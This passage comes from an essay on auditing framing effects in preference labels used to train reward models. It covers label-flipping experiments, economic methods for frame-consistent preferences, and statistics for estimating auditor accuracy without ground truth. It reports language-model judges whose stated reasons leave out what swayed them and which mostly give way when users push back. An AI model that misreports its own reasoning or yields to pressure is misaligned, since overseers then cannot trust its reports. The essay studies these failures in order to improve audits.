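In a separate experiment, Wu randomly reversed some of the labels in HH-RLHF before training a reward model on them. Reversing 10 per cent of the labels lowered accuracy on held-out comparisons by only 0.9 points, which an ordinary quality check would probably miss. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies was more sensitive, halving when about 16 per cent of the labels were wrong for a small model and about 33 per cent for a larger one.

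Reversing labels at random narrows the gap between two replies but usually doesn't change which one is ahead. If 90 of 100 raters prefer reply A, reversing a random tenth of their labels leaves about 82 in favour of A. The model should still score A higher, so the small drop in accuracy is partly reassuring.

Framing could do more damage than randomly reversing labels, because it probably influences raters most when they have only a slight preference. Wu's results fit this concern. Randomly reversing 30 per cent of the labels changed about 20 per cent of the smaller model's preferences, but reversing the 30 per cent with the smallest score gaps changed about 40 per cent.

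Wu also left the held-out labels untouched. Developers auditing a real dataset can't do this, because their held-out labels come from the same interface as their training labels. A reward model that has learned a framing effect might therefore score better on those labels, because it correctly predicts the approvals caused by the framing.

### What explanations leave out

A 1977 experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, which Wu cites, is closer to framing. They asked people to compare four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned its position. Instead, they explained their choices by differences that did not exist. An auditor who read these explanations would have found no sign that position influenced the choices.

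Language models can also give reasons that omit what influenced their choice. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-4o, to choose between two replies and give a reason. They labelled one reply as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, the swap changed how often GPT-4o chose the first reply by 30 percentage points, but none of its reasons mentioned the dates. Qwen3-235B mentioned them in 57 per cent of its reasons, and its choices still shifted by 32 points. Some preference for a recent answer may be sensible on factual questions, but a good explanation should then mention the date. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that audits based on models' stated reasons would miss much of this kind of bias.

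A model that describes its own biases is not necessarily less biased. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested how well six recent models could match answers to their writers' ages, then revealed the correct matches and asked the models to explain their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 referred to stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations, far more often than any other model. In a separate part of the test, it had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence. This is one model on one task, but it is a reason not to treat fluent self-criticism as evidence of good judgment.

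Explanations can still help an auditor. If a rater says that the train times are correct, the auditor can look them up. If her reason describes only the reply she rejected, she may have clicked the wrong button. If she says she took "worse" to mean "less polite", the question needs rewriting. But an explanation that doesn't mention the frame is very weak evidence that the approval is sound, because people and models often fail to mention what influenced them. An auditor who passes every approval that comes with a sensible explanation will probably have low sensitivity.

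### Telling a model what it chose

Wu also tested 15 language models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, as judges, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model chose between two replies and explained its choice. In the calm-misattribution condition, the next message cheerfully stated that the model had preferred the other reply and asked what made that reply stronger. Nine models accepted at most 1.5 per cent of these false statements, while the other six accepted between 4 and 33 per cent.

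This test is easier than the human one because the model's first answer remains in the conversation, where the model can read it. Wu therefore ran a version in which the first answer was a letter without reasoning. Acceptance of false statements rose significantly in four models (from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent in DeepSeek-R1), but six still rejected nearly all of them. Wu concludes that detection relies on shallow text matching, though this describes some models better than others. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can keep track of its answer, but an auditor needs to know what caused it.

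In the pressure condition, the message described the model's choice correctly but said the other reply was much better and told the model to reconsider. The median acceptance rate was 91.4 per cent across 13 models (Wu excluded two because of a coding error). If an auditor reveals an opinion to such a model, it will usually give the same opinion.

Newer models may be harder to sway. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus, mostly on classification tasks such as deciding whether a text is toxic. The most effective opening challenge, a made-up claim that three independent reviewers disagreed, changed about 27 per cent of verdicts. This is far below Wu's figure, even though the study favoured uncertain items, but the tasks differ too much to attribute the whole difference to newer models. When another language model adapted its arguments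 over ten turns, it changed between 62 and 91 per cent of verdicts, depending on the task. Where correct labels existed, most changes under pressure were for the worse.

A developer can avoid this problem by asking the model once and not arguing with it.

### Whether a model can be an independent auditor

Developers usually train the language models they use as judges on human approvals. If raters rewarded confident prose, the judge may have learned to reward it too, and will then accept approvals that were caused by the framing. *Jagged Judges* cites earlier research that identifies human preference data as a source of models' tendency to give in to users. But a model may not share every human weakness, so a developer has to test it on each kind of frame.

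Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran such tests on five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. After subtracting the verdict changes that occur when a model sees the same prompt again, they found that swapping the order of two replies changed at most 6 verdicts in 100, compared with 37 and 21 for two older models. A current model could therefore be a useful check on human raters who favour whichever reply comes first.

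The same models remain sensitive to style. On questions with definite answers, Lukassen and colleagues padded some replies and rewrote others in an emotional tone. This lowered the judges' average accuracy from 94–98 per cent to 77–84 per cent. They acknowledge that the rewrites may also have made replies less clear. Some of the changed verdicts may therefore be reasonable.

Adding a second model may not help much. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The prompts that changed these models' verdicts were largely the same ones that changed the 2026 language models' verdicts, and the prompts' effects on the two groups had a correlation of 0.95. Five of the eight decision models and one of the language models belonged to the Qwen family, so shared ancestry may explain part of this overlap.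 *DeFrame* (2026) also found that, on a given task, several models tended to be vulnerable to framing in the same direction.

The auditor's instructions can also affect its verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two supposedly equivalent prompts for a judge on ten questions, and the majority verdict changed on several of them. However, one prompt also gave step-by-step instructions, so the two may have differed in more than wording. The developer should probably also hide the rater's original score from the auditor, since *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that earlier scores compromise a judge's independence.

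Models have a practical advantage over human auditors because they start each new conversation with no memory of the last. A developer can ask the same model which travel reply is better in one conversation and which is worse in another, and its first answer can't influence its second. This shows how much those two wordings affect the model but, like re-rating, does not reveal a stable preference for lively prose. To test for one, the developer could give the model pairs in which the livelier reply has the wrong train times and count how often it prefers that reply.

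## Comparing approvals across several framings

The third way out of the regress is to ask raters the same question in several ways and rely on the answers that stay the same. Economists face a similar problem when inferring what people want from choices that depend on a default or the order of a list, and they have worked out fairly precisely what such comparisons can establish. Their methods can estimate how many approvals depend on the frame, if someone has correctly decided what counts as a frame.

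### Choices that no frame reverses

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) proposed a strict rule under which one option ranks above another only if a person never chooses the second when the first is available. A rater therefore counts as preferring the lively travel reply only if she picks it when asked "Which response is better?" and picks the other when asked "Which response is worse?" If her answers conflict, the comparison stays undecided.

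Under this rule, an auditor never has to tell a rater that she chose wrongly. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that the rule's rankings cannot run in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. But their proof assumes that people also choose from larger sets, and feedback datasets often contain only pairs, so a rater who made those three choices in separate comparisons would still produce a circle. If she then picked A from all three replies together, C would no longer rank above A, which would break the circle.

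If a preference counts only when it holds under every framing, many comparisons remain undecided. Adding framings can only increase their number, because a single reversal cancels a preference. Bernheim and Rangel accept that if analysts counted every conceivable situation, choices might become "essentially useless as a normative guide". They therefore allow analysts to exclude situations that confuse or manipulate people, but this brings back the question of who decides which wording is manipulative.

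A developer also has to decide how to handle the undecided comparisons. Recording them as ties would teach the reward model that the replies are equally good, which the rater never said. Leaving them out would probably remove many comparisons between replies of similar quality.

### What two groups of raters can reveal

To apply this rule, the developer needs each rater's answer under every frame, but most datasets contain only one answer per rater. A rater who sees both wordings may also remember her first answer and repeat it. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, which appeared in a journal in 2020, avoid both problems by comparing groups that each see one frame. Their method covers choices between two options and rests on four assumptions:

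- Frame separability means that a person's preference between the options doesn't depend on the frame. In an audit, this is the equivalence judgment, the decision that two presentations differ only in frame.
- Frame exogeneity means that the frame a person sees is unrelated to how she would answer under either one. Random assignment ensures this.
- The consistency principle is that a person who would choose the same option under both frames really prefers it.
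- Frame monotonicity means that the frame moves everyone it affects in the same direction.

Suppose a developer randomly divides 1,000 raters into two equal groups and shows both groups the same travel replies. The developer asks one group "Which response is better?" and the other "Which response is worse?" In the first group, 70 per cent favour the lively reply, compared with only 50 per cent in the second. The first wording is therefore the favourable frame for the lively reply.

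If the favourable frame can only push people towards the lively reply, anyone who favours that reply under the unfavourable frame would also favour it under the other. So 50 per cent of raters always approve of it. Similarly, the 30 per cent who reject it under the favourable frame would reject it under either. The remaining 20 per cent are swayed. Consistent raters, whose answer is the same under both frames, make up 80 per cent of the total, and the share of them who approve is

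50 / (50 + 30) = 62.5 per cent.

The calculation works because only consistent raters answer against the frame. In this example, 250 people approve despite the unfavourable wording and 150 reject despite the favourable wording. The wording swayed none of them, so the developer can treat all 400 answers as sound without asking another person to review them. About 100 of the 350 approvals under the favourable wording are frame-driven, but the developer can't tell which ones.

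Showing each wording to half the raters and pooling the answers would give a different result, 60 per cent. Each swayed rater would approve or reject depending on which wording she saw, which would pull the average towards 50 per cent. Goldin and Reck point out that this could change the outcome of a referendum that needs more than a simple majority.

### Raters who react against the frame

Some raters may move in the opposite direction. For example, a rater might pick the dull reply when asked which is better, because she is looking for reliability, and pick it again when asked which is worse, because she notices how boring it is. Goldin and Reck call such people frame-defiers. The same results, 70 and 50 per cent, could occur with very different numbers of frame-defiers.

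| | No defiers | 10% defiers | 30% defiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve under both frames | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Approve under neither | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| Approve only under the favourable frame | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Approval among consistent raters | 62.5% | 66.7% | 100% |
| Frame-driven share of approvals under the favourable frame | 29% | 43% | 71% |

Without monotonicity, the 20-point gap between the groups is only a lower bound on the share of raters swayed towards the lively reply. Approval among consistent raters could be anywhere from 62.5 to 100 per cent. Goldin and Reck also show that a majority may choose one option under both frames even though most people prefer the other.

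Random answers cause a similar problem. Suppose 30 per cent of raters firmly approve, 30 per cent firmly reject and 40 per cent answer at random. About half of the raters approve under either frame, so the formula, which compares groups, classifies everyone as consistent. A developer could identify the raters who answer at random by repeating items in the same wording.

There is some evidence that people resist a frame. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, gave 597 people a report that girls and boys perform equally well at math, then asked which group was naturally more skilled. Some read that girls do "just as well as" boys, which makes boys sound like the standard, and others read the reverse. Among participants who did not name these statements as an influence on their answer, 77 per cent chose boys after the first version and 35 per cent after the second.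 Among those who did, the figures were 51 and 29 per cent, so the wording still influenced them, but less. In earlier experiments, people who named the statements sometimes moved in the opposite direction.

Auditors cannot test monotonicity directly when each person sees only one frame, but they can sometimes disprove it by finding a subgroup of raters who approve less often under the supposedly favourable wording. If they find no such subgroup, the assumption becomes more plausible, but every subgroup could still contain a few defiers.

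### Estimating what swayed raters prefer

Even if all four assumptions hold, the figure of 62.5 per cent describes only the consistent raters. If none of the swayed raters really prefer the lively reply, 50 per cent of all raters prefer it. If all the swayed raters really prefer it, the figure is 70 per cent. The developer can't narrow this range from the data without assuming something about how swayed raters resemble or differ from the others.

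If we make the simplest assumption, that consistent and swayed raters have the same preferences on average, then the 62.5 per cent figure applies to all raters. But the two groups may well differ. For example, people who travel a lot may care about train times and also be harder to sway, because they know what they want from a reply.

Goldin and Reck suggest comparing people with similar observable characteristics. Suppose half of the raters are experienced, and 55 per cent of them approve under either frame. Among the inexperienced half, 85 per cent approve under the favourable frame and 45 per cent under the unfavourable one. The overall figures are still 70 and 50 per cent, but all the swayed raters are inexperienced. Of the inexperienced raters who answer consistently, three-quarters approve. If the swayed raters share the preferences of other inexperienced raters, the estimate for everyone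 rises to 65 per cent. The developer must still assume that the swayed raters don't differ from their peers in any other way, such as how carefully they read.

Another approach is to change how easily the frame sways people without changing what they prefer. Goldin and Reck call such a change a decision quality instrument, and give time pressure as an example. Suppose raters with more time approve 62 per cent of the time under the favourable frame and 52 per cent under the unfavourable one. Then 52 per cent always approve, up 2 points, and 38 per cent never do, up 8 points. Of the 10 per cent of raters who have become consistent, only a fifth prefer the lively reply. The raters who are still swayed may have similar preferences, but this is a guess.

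Extra time may be a poor instrument for rating chatbots, because it also helps raters notice factual errors. A hurried rater might miss the wrong train times and approve the lively reply under both wordings. With more time she would reject it, so her consistent approval was a mistake, which violates the consistency principle.

### Enrolment in a pension plan

Goldin and Reck applied their method to a large American health care and insurance firm that changed its pension policy in April 1998. Until then, new employees joined the plan only if they signed up. Afterwards, the firm enrolled them unless they opted out. Enrolment was 49.1 per cent under the first policy and 85.9 per cent under the second.

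If the default moved everyone it affected in the same direction, 63.2 per cent of employees would have made the same choice under either policy. Of these consistent employees, 77.7 per cent preferred to enrol. Averaging the enrolment rates under the two policies would give 67.5 per cent. The estimated share of all employees who prefer to enrol depends on further assumptions.

| Assumption | Employees who prefer to enrol |
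|---|---|
| The first three assumptions, without monotonicity | 35.0% to 100% |
| All four assumptions | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| Also, consistent employees are at least as likely to prefer enrolment | 49.1% to 77.7% |
| Or, consistency is unrelated to preference | 77.7% |
| Or, it is unrelated among people of similar pay, age, sex and race | 75.0% |
| Or, people follow the default when they have little at stake | 69.2% |

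The last four rows add different assumptions to the original four. Groups with more consistent employees also had stronger preferences for enrolment, which makes the 77.7 per cent estimate for all employees doubtful. The last three estimates imply that most employees prefer to enrol, but they differ by more than eight percentage points, and the data alone don't show which is right.

Because the firm did not assign policies at random, Goldin and Reck have to assume that employees hired before and after the change would have responded similarly to either policy. They support this by showing that the two groups had similar observable characteristics. A developer can avoid this assumption by randomising the wording.

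The study also includes a check that doesn't depend on choices about enrolment. Employees had to stay at the firm for two years to keep its matching contributions, so those who expected to leave sooner had less reason to join. Groups with low estimated preferences for enrolment tended to have fewer people still at the firm after two years. This is encouraging, although it doesn't rule out other mistakes, such as employees giving too little weight to retirement. A developer could look for a similar connection between users' estimated preferences and what they later do with the replies.

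### Experiments that vary the annotation task

Developers could run such comparisons fairly easily, because they control the annotation screen. In Kern and colleagues' 2023 experiment with five screen layouts, one group of annotators labelled all their tweets for offensive language and then for hate speech, and called 59.0 per cent of them offensive. A group that worked in the reverse order called 54.4 per cent offensive. Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue may have reduced the quality of the second set of labels. If so, the gap partly reflects how much attention annotators paid and is not purely an effect of presentation.

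The rate of hate speech labels in that experiment ranged from 26.8 per cent with one layout to 33.5 per cent with another. If switching from the first layout to the second never made anyone less likely to apply the label, Goldin and Reck's formula implies that 6.7 per cent of judgments depended on which of the two people saw. But the experiment provides no evidence that everyone moved in the same direction, so the true share could be much higher.

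Kern and colleagues also trained small language models on the labels from each layout. The models did not do better on test labels from their own layout, although they could have learned its peculiarities. On test labels from all five layouts together, their accuracy at identifying offensive language ranged from 77.2 to 80.2 per cent. The layout therefore affected the models somewhat, but testing each one only on labels from its own layout would not reliably have revealed this.

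*Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, from September 2026, repeated the task with seven language models, including GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4. The researchers kept the definitions and basic instructions fixed but varied whether the models labelled tweets one at a time or in batches, whether they judged offensive language and hate speech together, and whether they gave a confidence score. The researchers ran each of the 12 designs three times on the same 3,000 tweets that Kern and colleagues used.

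The models were much more stable when the design stayed the same. Median agreement was 0.91 between repeated runs of the same design and 0.76 between designs, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5 to 53.0 per cent, depending on the model and the design. A developer who only repeated one design would therefore have seen little sign that the labels depended on it.

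The results also cast doubt on monotonicity. Presenting tweets in batches raised the rate of hate speech labels in three models and lowered it in four. These changes partly cancelled out, so the average increase was only 1.8 points. Judging both categories together raised the models' rate of offensive language labels by 2.7 points but lowered the human rate by 6.0 points. A developer can't assume that a layout that makes people more lenient will also make a model judge more lenient, or that two model judges will respond the same way.

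The developer doesn't need to assume monotonicity for models, because she can give the same model every design in separate conversations and count the changes in each direction. But models differ too much from human raters for these counts to replace a test on people.

### Deciding whether the question is the same

All of these calculations depend on the equivalence judgment. Bernheim and Rangel suggest a way to separate frame from substance. When one person chooses for another, some features of the choice still matter to the person who receives the result, and others don't. A car's colour matters to its owner no matter who picks the car, but the order in which a salesman listed the colours does not. This test fits annotation well because raters choose replies on behalf of users. Users never see the rater's question or which reply was on the left, so these are plausible frames. They do see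 whether a reply is lively or dull, so by this test its tone is part of the substance. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that other analysts may classify features differently.

A rater can learn something from the way a question is framed, even if users never see the question. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that logically equivalent frames must also be equivalent in information, meaning that people can't learn anything relevant to their decision from the speaker's choice of frame. Calling beef "75% lean" may suggest that most beef is fattier, while "25% fat" may suggest that most beef is leaner. Someone who likes the beef better when it is called "75% lean" may simply have understood what the seller implied.

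Raters may similarly infer what the developer wants from the wording of a question. "Which response is worse?" could suggest that the developer expects both replies to have faults and wants raters to look for them. A conscientious rater might then check the train times, which she would not have done if asked which reply was better. If her answer changed because she inferred a different task, it would be odd to call the change a mistake.

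Holmes and colleagues provide evidence that readers' inferences about a writer's beliefs contribute to framing effects. They tested whether participants could infer a writer's beliefs from the order of two groups in a sentence, and predict the order from the writer's beliefs. People whose answers about math ability matched what a report implied averaged 80 per cent on this test, compared with 70 per cent for those whose answers went against it. Each person read only one version of the report, so the experiment doesn't show which people were swayed. But if the pattern holds for chatbot ratings, selecting raters who are consistent across framings could favour those who miss what a question implies.

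A developer could adapt this test to check a pair of questions. After raters answer, she could ask them what they think she wanted and how good they think she expected the replies to be. If raters who saw different wordings answer these follow-ups differently, the wordings probably carry different information. She could also tell raters that a computer chose the wording at random, which should give them less reason to read anything into it, although they might do so anyway. Goldin and Reck thought it unlikely that employees had treated the pension default as advice from their employer, because employees who had not been enrolled automatically did not move their contributions towards the default rate.

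All of these checks require judgment, but some designs require far less of it. If the developer varies only the question above each pair of replies, she makes one decision about equivalence for the whole dataset, and critics can examine it. If she rewrites the prompts themselves, she has to decide whether each rewrite is equivalent to the original, and the two app prompts in PluriHarms show how easily such a decision can go wrong. Varying the question therefore limits the regress better, though it can't detect framing effects caused by the wording of particular prompts.

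### Whether there is a preference underneath

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden raised a more basic objection in 2016. They argued that economists who try to remove framing effects from people's choices assume that each person has something like a rational agent inside, with preferences that don't depend on context. They saw little psychological reason to believe this. If they are right, it makes no sense to ask what the swayed 20 per cent of raters really prefer, because those raters may have no preference beyond approving under one wording and rejecting under the other.

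Bernheim and Rangel treat choices themselves as the guide to welfare, whatever mental process produced them, so their approach doesn't need a hidden preference. When choices conflict, they leave the comparison undecided. Bernheim later defended this approach by arguing that basing welfare on well-being instead raises serious conceptual difficulties, whether economists infer well-being from choices or measure it directly. This answers the objection, but a developer who accepts it has to train a model without a verdict on the undecided comparisons.

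Goldin and Reck assume that people have preferences, but part of their method works without assuming this of everyone. They note that someone who thinks inconsistent people have no relevant preferences can stop after estimating the preferences of consistent ones. In the travel example, the developer would report only that 62.5 per cent of consistent raters favour the lively reply and that 20 per cent of all raters have no settled view. Even this may overstate how many raters have settled views, because a rater who gave the same answer under two wordings might change it under a third.

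The objection matters most when the answer depends on people's preferences, as with how blunt a chatbot should be, and less when the answer is factual.

### Errors that every frame shares

An answer can stay the same in every frame tested and still be wrong. Goldin and Reck give the example of people who put too much weight on immediate rewards. If an experimenter varies only which payment is the default, these people may take the smaller, earlier payment every time. The method classifies them as consistent and treats their choice as their true preference. The experimenter could discover the problem by also varying how soon both payments arrive, but she would have to suspect it first.

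Consistent raters may also be answering a different question from the one the developer intended. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always understands "helpful" to mean "informative". Her ratings may be stable over time and reflect a real preference, but they may not measure the quality the developer wanted to measure. They recommend other methods to find such cases, including interviews about how annotators understand the criteria.

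Adding more wordings of the same question won't help if none of them changes the source of the error. Suppose 60 per cent of raters overlook wrong train times whenever a reply is lively. Asking which reply is better, worse, preferable or more useful may produce the same majority each time. To find the error, an auditor could give raters a lively and a dull version of the same inaccurate reply and count how many notice the mistake in each. The auditor would still need a timetable to know that the train times were wrong.

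## What agreement can show when no correct labels exist

An auditor without a timetable might still learn something from other auditors. If several people examine the same approvals and mostly flag the same ones, they may have noticed something real. Statisticians have worked on this idea since the 1970s, mainly in medicine, where doctors may have several imperfect tests for a disease and no perfect one. Agreement between tests can reveal how accurate each one is, but only if the tests don't tend to make the same mistakes.

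In an audit, the counterpart of having the disease is being a frame-driven approval rather than a sound one. The developer can't observe this directly and sees only the auditors' fallible reports. She wants to estimate θ, the share of frame-driven approvals, without knowing the auditors' sensitivity or specificity. With a single auditor, as in the earlier example of 1,000 approvals, she has three unknowns and only one useful count.

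### Estimating accuracy from agreement

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate observers' error rates from patient records when nobody knows the patients' true responses. In an audit, the algorithm might start by treating the majority verdict on each approval as correct. Like Huang and colleagues' method, it then alternates between estimating each auditor's error rates and recalculating how likely each approval is to be frame-driven, until the estimates converge.

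Majority voting implicitly assumes that annotators are equally reliable and statistically independent, as Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*. Dawid and Skene's model drops the first assumption but keeps a version of the second, called conditional independence. This means that once the true state of an approval is fixed, one auditor's verdict provides no further information about another's.

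Suppose 200 of 1,000 approvals are frame-driven, and three auditors each have a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9. Each auditor flags about 220 approvals, and any two of them flag about 106 in common. If their flags were unrelated, they would have only about 48 in common. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, use a formula for this excess, which in the terms of an audit is

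excess agreement = (sensitivity₁ + specificity₁ − 1) × (sensitivity₂ + specificity₂ − 1) × θ(1 − θ).

Here the excess equals 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.0576, or about 58 approvals in 1,000. If an auditor flags at random, their sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, so the excess is zero. Agreement above the chance level is therefore good evidence that both auditors can tell the two kinds of approval apart, if their errors are conditionally independent.

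The developer can solve for all the unknowns only if she has at least as many free counts as unknowns. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, explain the arithmetic for medical tests. Three tests can give eight patterns of results, and since the total number of people tested is fixed, seven of the eight counts are free to vary. There are also seven unknowns: the share of people with the disease and two error rates for each test. With two tests, there are five unknowns but only three free counts.

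Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, overcame this shortfall by giving both tests to two populations, which supplies six free counts for six unknowns. Their method requires the disease to be more common in one population than in the other and each test to have the same error rates in both. They tried it on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using results from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium study. They estimated that 2.7 per cent of the first group and 71.7 per cent of the second had the disease, and that the tests missed 3.4 and 3.1 per cent of cases. These miss rates were very close to the 3.0 and 3.3 per cent found among 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been proven by laboratory culture.

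This success is a little surprising. Hui and Walter thought conditional independence was reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but both of their tests rely on a skin reaction on the arm, so both might miss a patient whose skin reacts weakly. The culture results suggest that this had little effect here, although they cover only missed cases, not false alarms.

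A developer could copy the design by having two auditors examine approvals from experienced and inexperienced raters. But the auditors may be worse at spotting the subtler framing effects that still influence experienced raters, and the auditors' error rates would then differ between the groups. Lewis and Torgerson warn that the method can perform very poorly when the two populations have similar rates of disease.

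### How a shared frame misleads the method

Auditors who share a frame are likely to violate conditional independence. Suppose three auditors' instructions lead them to associate lively prose with framing, so each flags 70 per cent of approvals of lively replies and 10 per cent of all others. If 200 of the 1,000 approvals are of lively replies, each auditor will flag about 220 approvals and each pair will have about 106 flags in common, as before. Dawid and Skene's method will again estimate that 20 per cent of approvals are frame-driven, with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9. These figures correctly describe how well the auditors detect lively replies, but the true share of frame-driven approvals could be 5 per cent or 60 per cent.

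Auditors can also miss the same cases. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) examines 1,000 responses that GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 had labelled as toxic or not, and for which experts had settled on a correct label. The models are old, but the data include every pattern of verdicts, so readers can calculate what Dawid and Skene's assumption would have implied without the experts' labels.

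| | Experts' labels | Estimate assuming independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses that are toxic | 65.0% | 51% |
| Sensitivity of GPT-4 | 79.5% | 97% |
| Sensitivity of GPT-4 Turbo | 66.2% | 87% |
| Sensitivity of Claude-2 | 34.5% | 43% |

The independence assumption makes all three models look better than they are. According to the experts' labels, the models all missed the same 14.2 per cent of toxic responses. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 4.5 per cent. The calculation treats most of these shared misses as correct verdicts on harmless responses, which lowers the estimated share of toxic responses and raises the models' estimated sensitivity. It would also overestimate the sensitivity of auditors who all overlook the same frame-driven approvals.

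The developer would see no sign of this in the data, because with seven free counts and seven unknowns, the mistaken estimates reproduce the observed pattern of verdicts almost perfectly.

Asking one model the same question many times creates a more extreme version of the problem, because a model presumably repeats its own errors more often than different people auditing the same approvals repeat each other's. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open-weight models each judge ten times whether an answer agreed with a reference answer. They collected 52,500 judgments across 42 combinations of model, prompt and test set. A method that assumed conditional independence underestimated the models' total error rate in all 42. Its 95 per cent intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers never contained the value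 calculated from human labels. On one of the two test sets, ten judgments carried only as much information as one or two independent ones.

### The mirror-image solution

Even when errors are independent, a second set of answers always fits the data equally well. The developer can find it by swapping the two hidden states, so that every approval she had considered frame-driven is classified as sound, and vice versa.

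| | First solution | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Frame-driven share | 20% | 80% |
| Sensitivity | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Specificity | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Approvals flagged | 22% | 22% |

Both solutions predict the same number of flags and the same amount of agreement between auditors. Hui and Walter choose between them by assuming that the sensitivity and specificity of the established test add up to more than 1, which means it does better than chance. They consider this reasonable for any test of practical value. The solution they reject is also implausible in their tuberculosis example, because it would mean that 97 per cent of people tested in the school district had the disease, compared with 28 per cent at the sanatorium.

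The mirror image is harder to dismiss in an audit, because developers have little idea what share of approvals depends on framing. A share of 80 per cent would be high, but in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, more than two-thirds of the people who chose the certain programme when it was described by lives saved would probably have rejected it when it was described by deaths.

Auditors may also do worse than chance. If they share the raters' frame, frame-driven approvals may look especially natural to them, while sound approvals that go against the frame look suspicious. Suppose 20 per cent of approvals are frame-driven, and auditors flag 5 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the sound ones. A method that assumes auditors do better than chance will then mistake the sound approvals for the frame-driven ones, because they are flagged more often, and report that 80 per cent of approvals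 are frame-driven.

The developer needs this assumption for only one auditor. Hanada and Futami point out that specifying the direction for one designated annotator is enough, so a single auditor known to do better than chance would rule out the mirror image. This doesn't help if the auditors' errors depend on each other in some unknown way.

### Why any share can fit the reports

Chen and colleagues show what remains when the developer makes no assumption about how errors are related. Let u be a pattern of reports, such as "the first and third auditors flagged this approval and the second did not". Let p(u) be how often that pattern occurs overall, q₀(u) how often it occurs among sound approvals, and q₁(u) how often it occurs among frame-driven ones. Then

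p(u) = (1 − θ)q₀(u) + θq₁(u).

The developer observes p but not q₀, q₁ or θ. Nothing prevents her from supposing that the auditors report the same patterns equally often for both kinds of approval, so that q₀ and q₁ both equal p. The right-hand side then becomes

(1 − θ)p(u) + θp(u) = p(u),

which is true for every θ from 0 to 1. This one line is the whole proof. It works for any number of auditors and any amount of agreement. If 100 auditors unanimously flag the same 220 approvals and pass the other 780, the frame-driven share could still be zero, 22 per cent or 100 per cent.

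Chen and colleagues write about reports from language models, and they expect the models to share errors because their training data overlap and their alignment procedures are similar. They present the result as a known fact about mixtures that researchers using language models need to take into account. Applying their algebra to human auditors is an inference, but the proof doesn't depend on who produced the reports.

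Collecting more reports doesn't solve the problem. Chen and colleagues consider methods that always produce an interval for the true share. They prove that if the interval contains the true share at least 95 per cent of the time, however the reports relate to the truth, the method must return the whole range from 0 to 100 per cent at least 90 per cent of the time.

Assuming that auditors flag frame-driven approvals at least as often as sound ones doesn't narrow the range, because they could still flag both equally often, however far-fetched that may seem for competent auditors. Even knowing that an auditor flags frame-driven approvals more often, and by how much, may not narrow it. Suppose we know that one auditor flags 22 per cent of all approvals, and that her rate is 10 percentage points higher for frame-driven approvals than for sound ones. Her overall rate would be 22 per cent if 10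 per cent of approvals were frame-driven and she flagged 31 per cent of them and 21 per cent of the rest. It would also be 22 per cent if 90 per cent were frame-driven and she flagged 23 per cent of them and 13 per cent of the rest.

### Bounds from known accuracy

The developer can narrow the range if she knows her auditor's minimum accuracy. Let w be the share of approvals that the auditor flags, a the auditor's lowest possible sensitivity, and b the auditor's lowest possible specificity.

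The auditor flags at least a share a of the frame-driven approvals, so w is at least aθ, and θ can be no larger than w/a. For the lower limit, suppose that she flags every frame-driven approval and as many sound ones as her specificity allows. Then w is at most θ + (1 − b)(1 − θ), and rearranging this gives

(w + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ w/a.

Any limit below zero becomes zero, and any limit above 1 becomes 1. Some examples show how much depends on a and b.

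| Flagged share (w) | Sensitivity at least (a) | Specificity at least (b) | Frame-driven share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 0.7 | 0.9 | 13% to 31% |
| 22% | 0.4 | 0.9 | 13% to 55% |
| 22% | 0.2 | 0.9 | 13% to 100% |
| 22% | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0% to 31% |
| 12% | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2% to 60% |

If the developer knew that sensitivity was exactly 0.7 and specificity exactly 0.9, the answer in the first row would be 20 per cent. The range is wider because 0.7 and 0.9 are only minimums. In the third row, there is no upper limit because the auditor may share the raters' frame and miss up to four-fifths of the frame-driven approvals. The fourth row has no useful lower limit because all the flags could be false alarms.

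Chen and colleagues prove that these limits are as narrow as possible when each approval is either flagged or not flagged. If several auditors examine each approval, the developer can sometimes narrow the limits further by using the full distribution of flag counts. In a simulation with five reports per item, a true share of 65 per cent and minimum accuracies of 0.7, the simple limits were 38 and 81 per cent, and using the full distribution narrowed them to 48 and 78 per cent.

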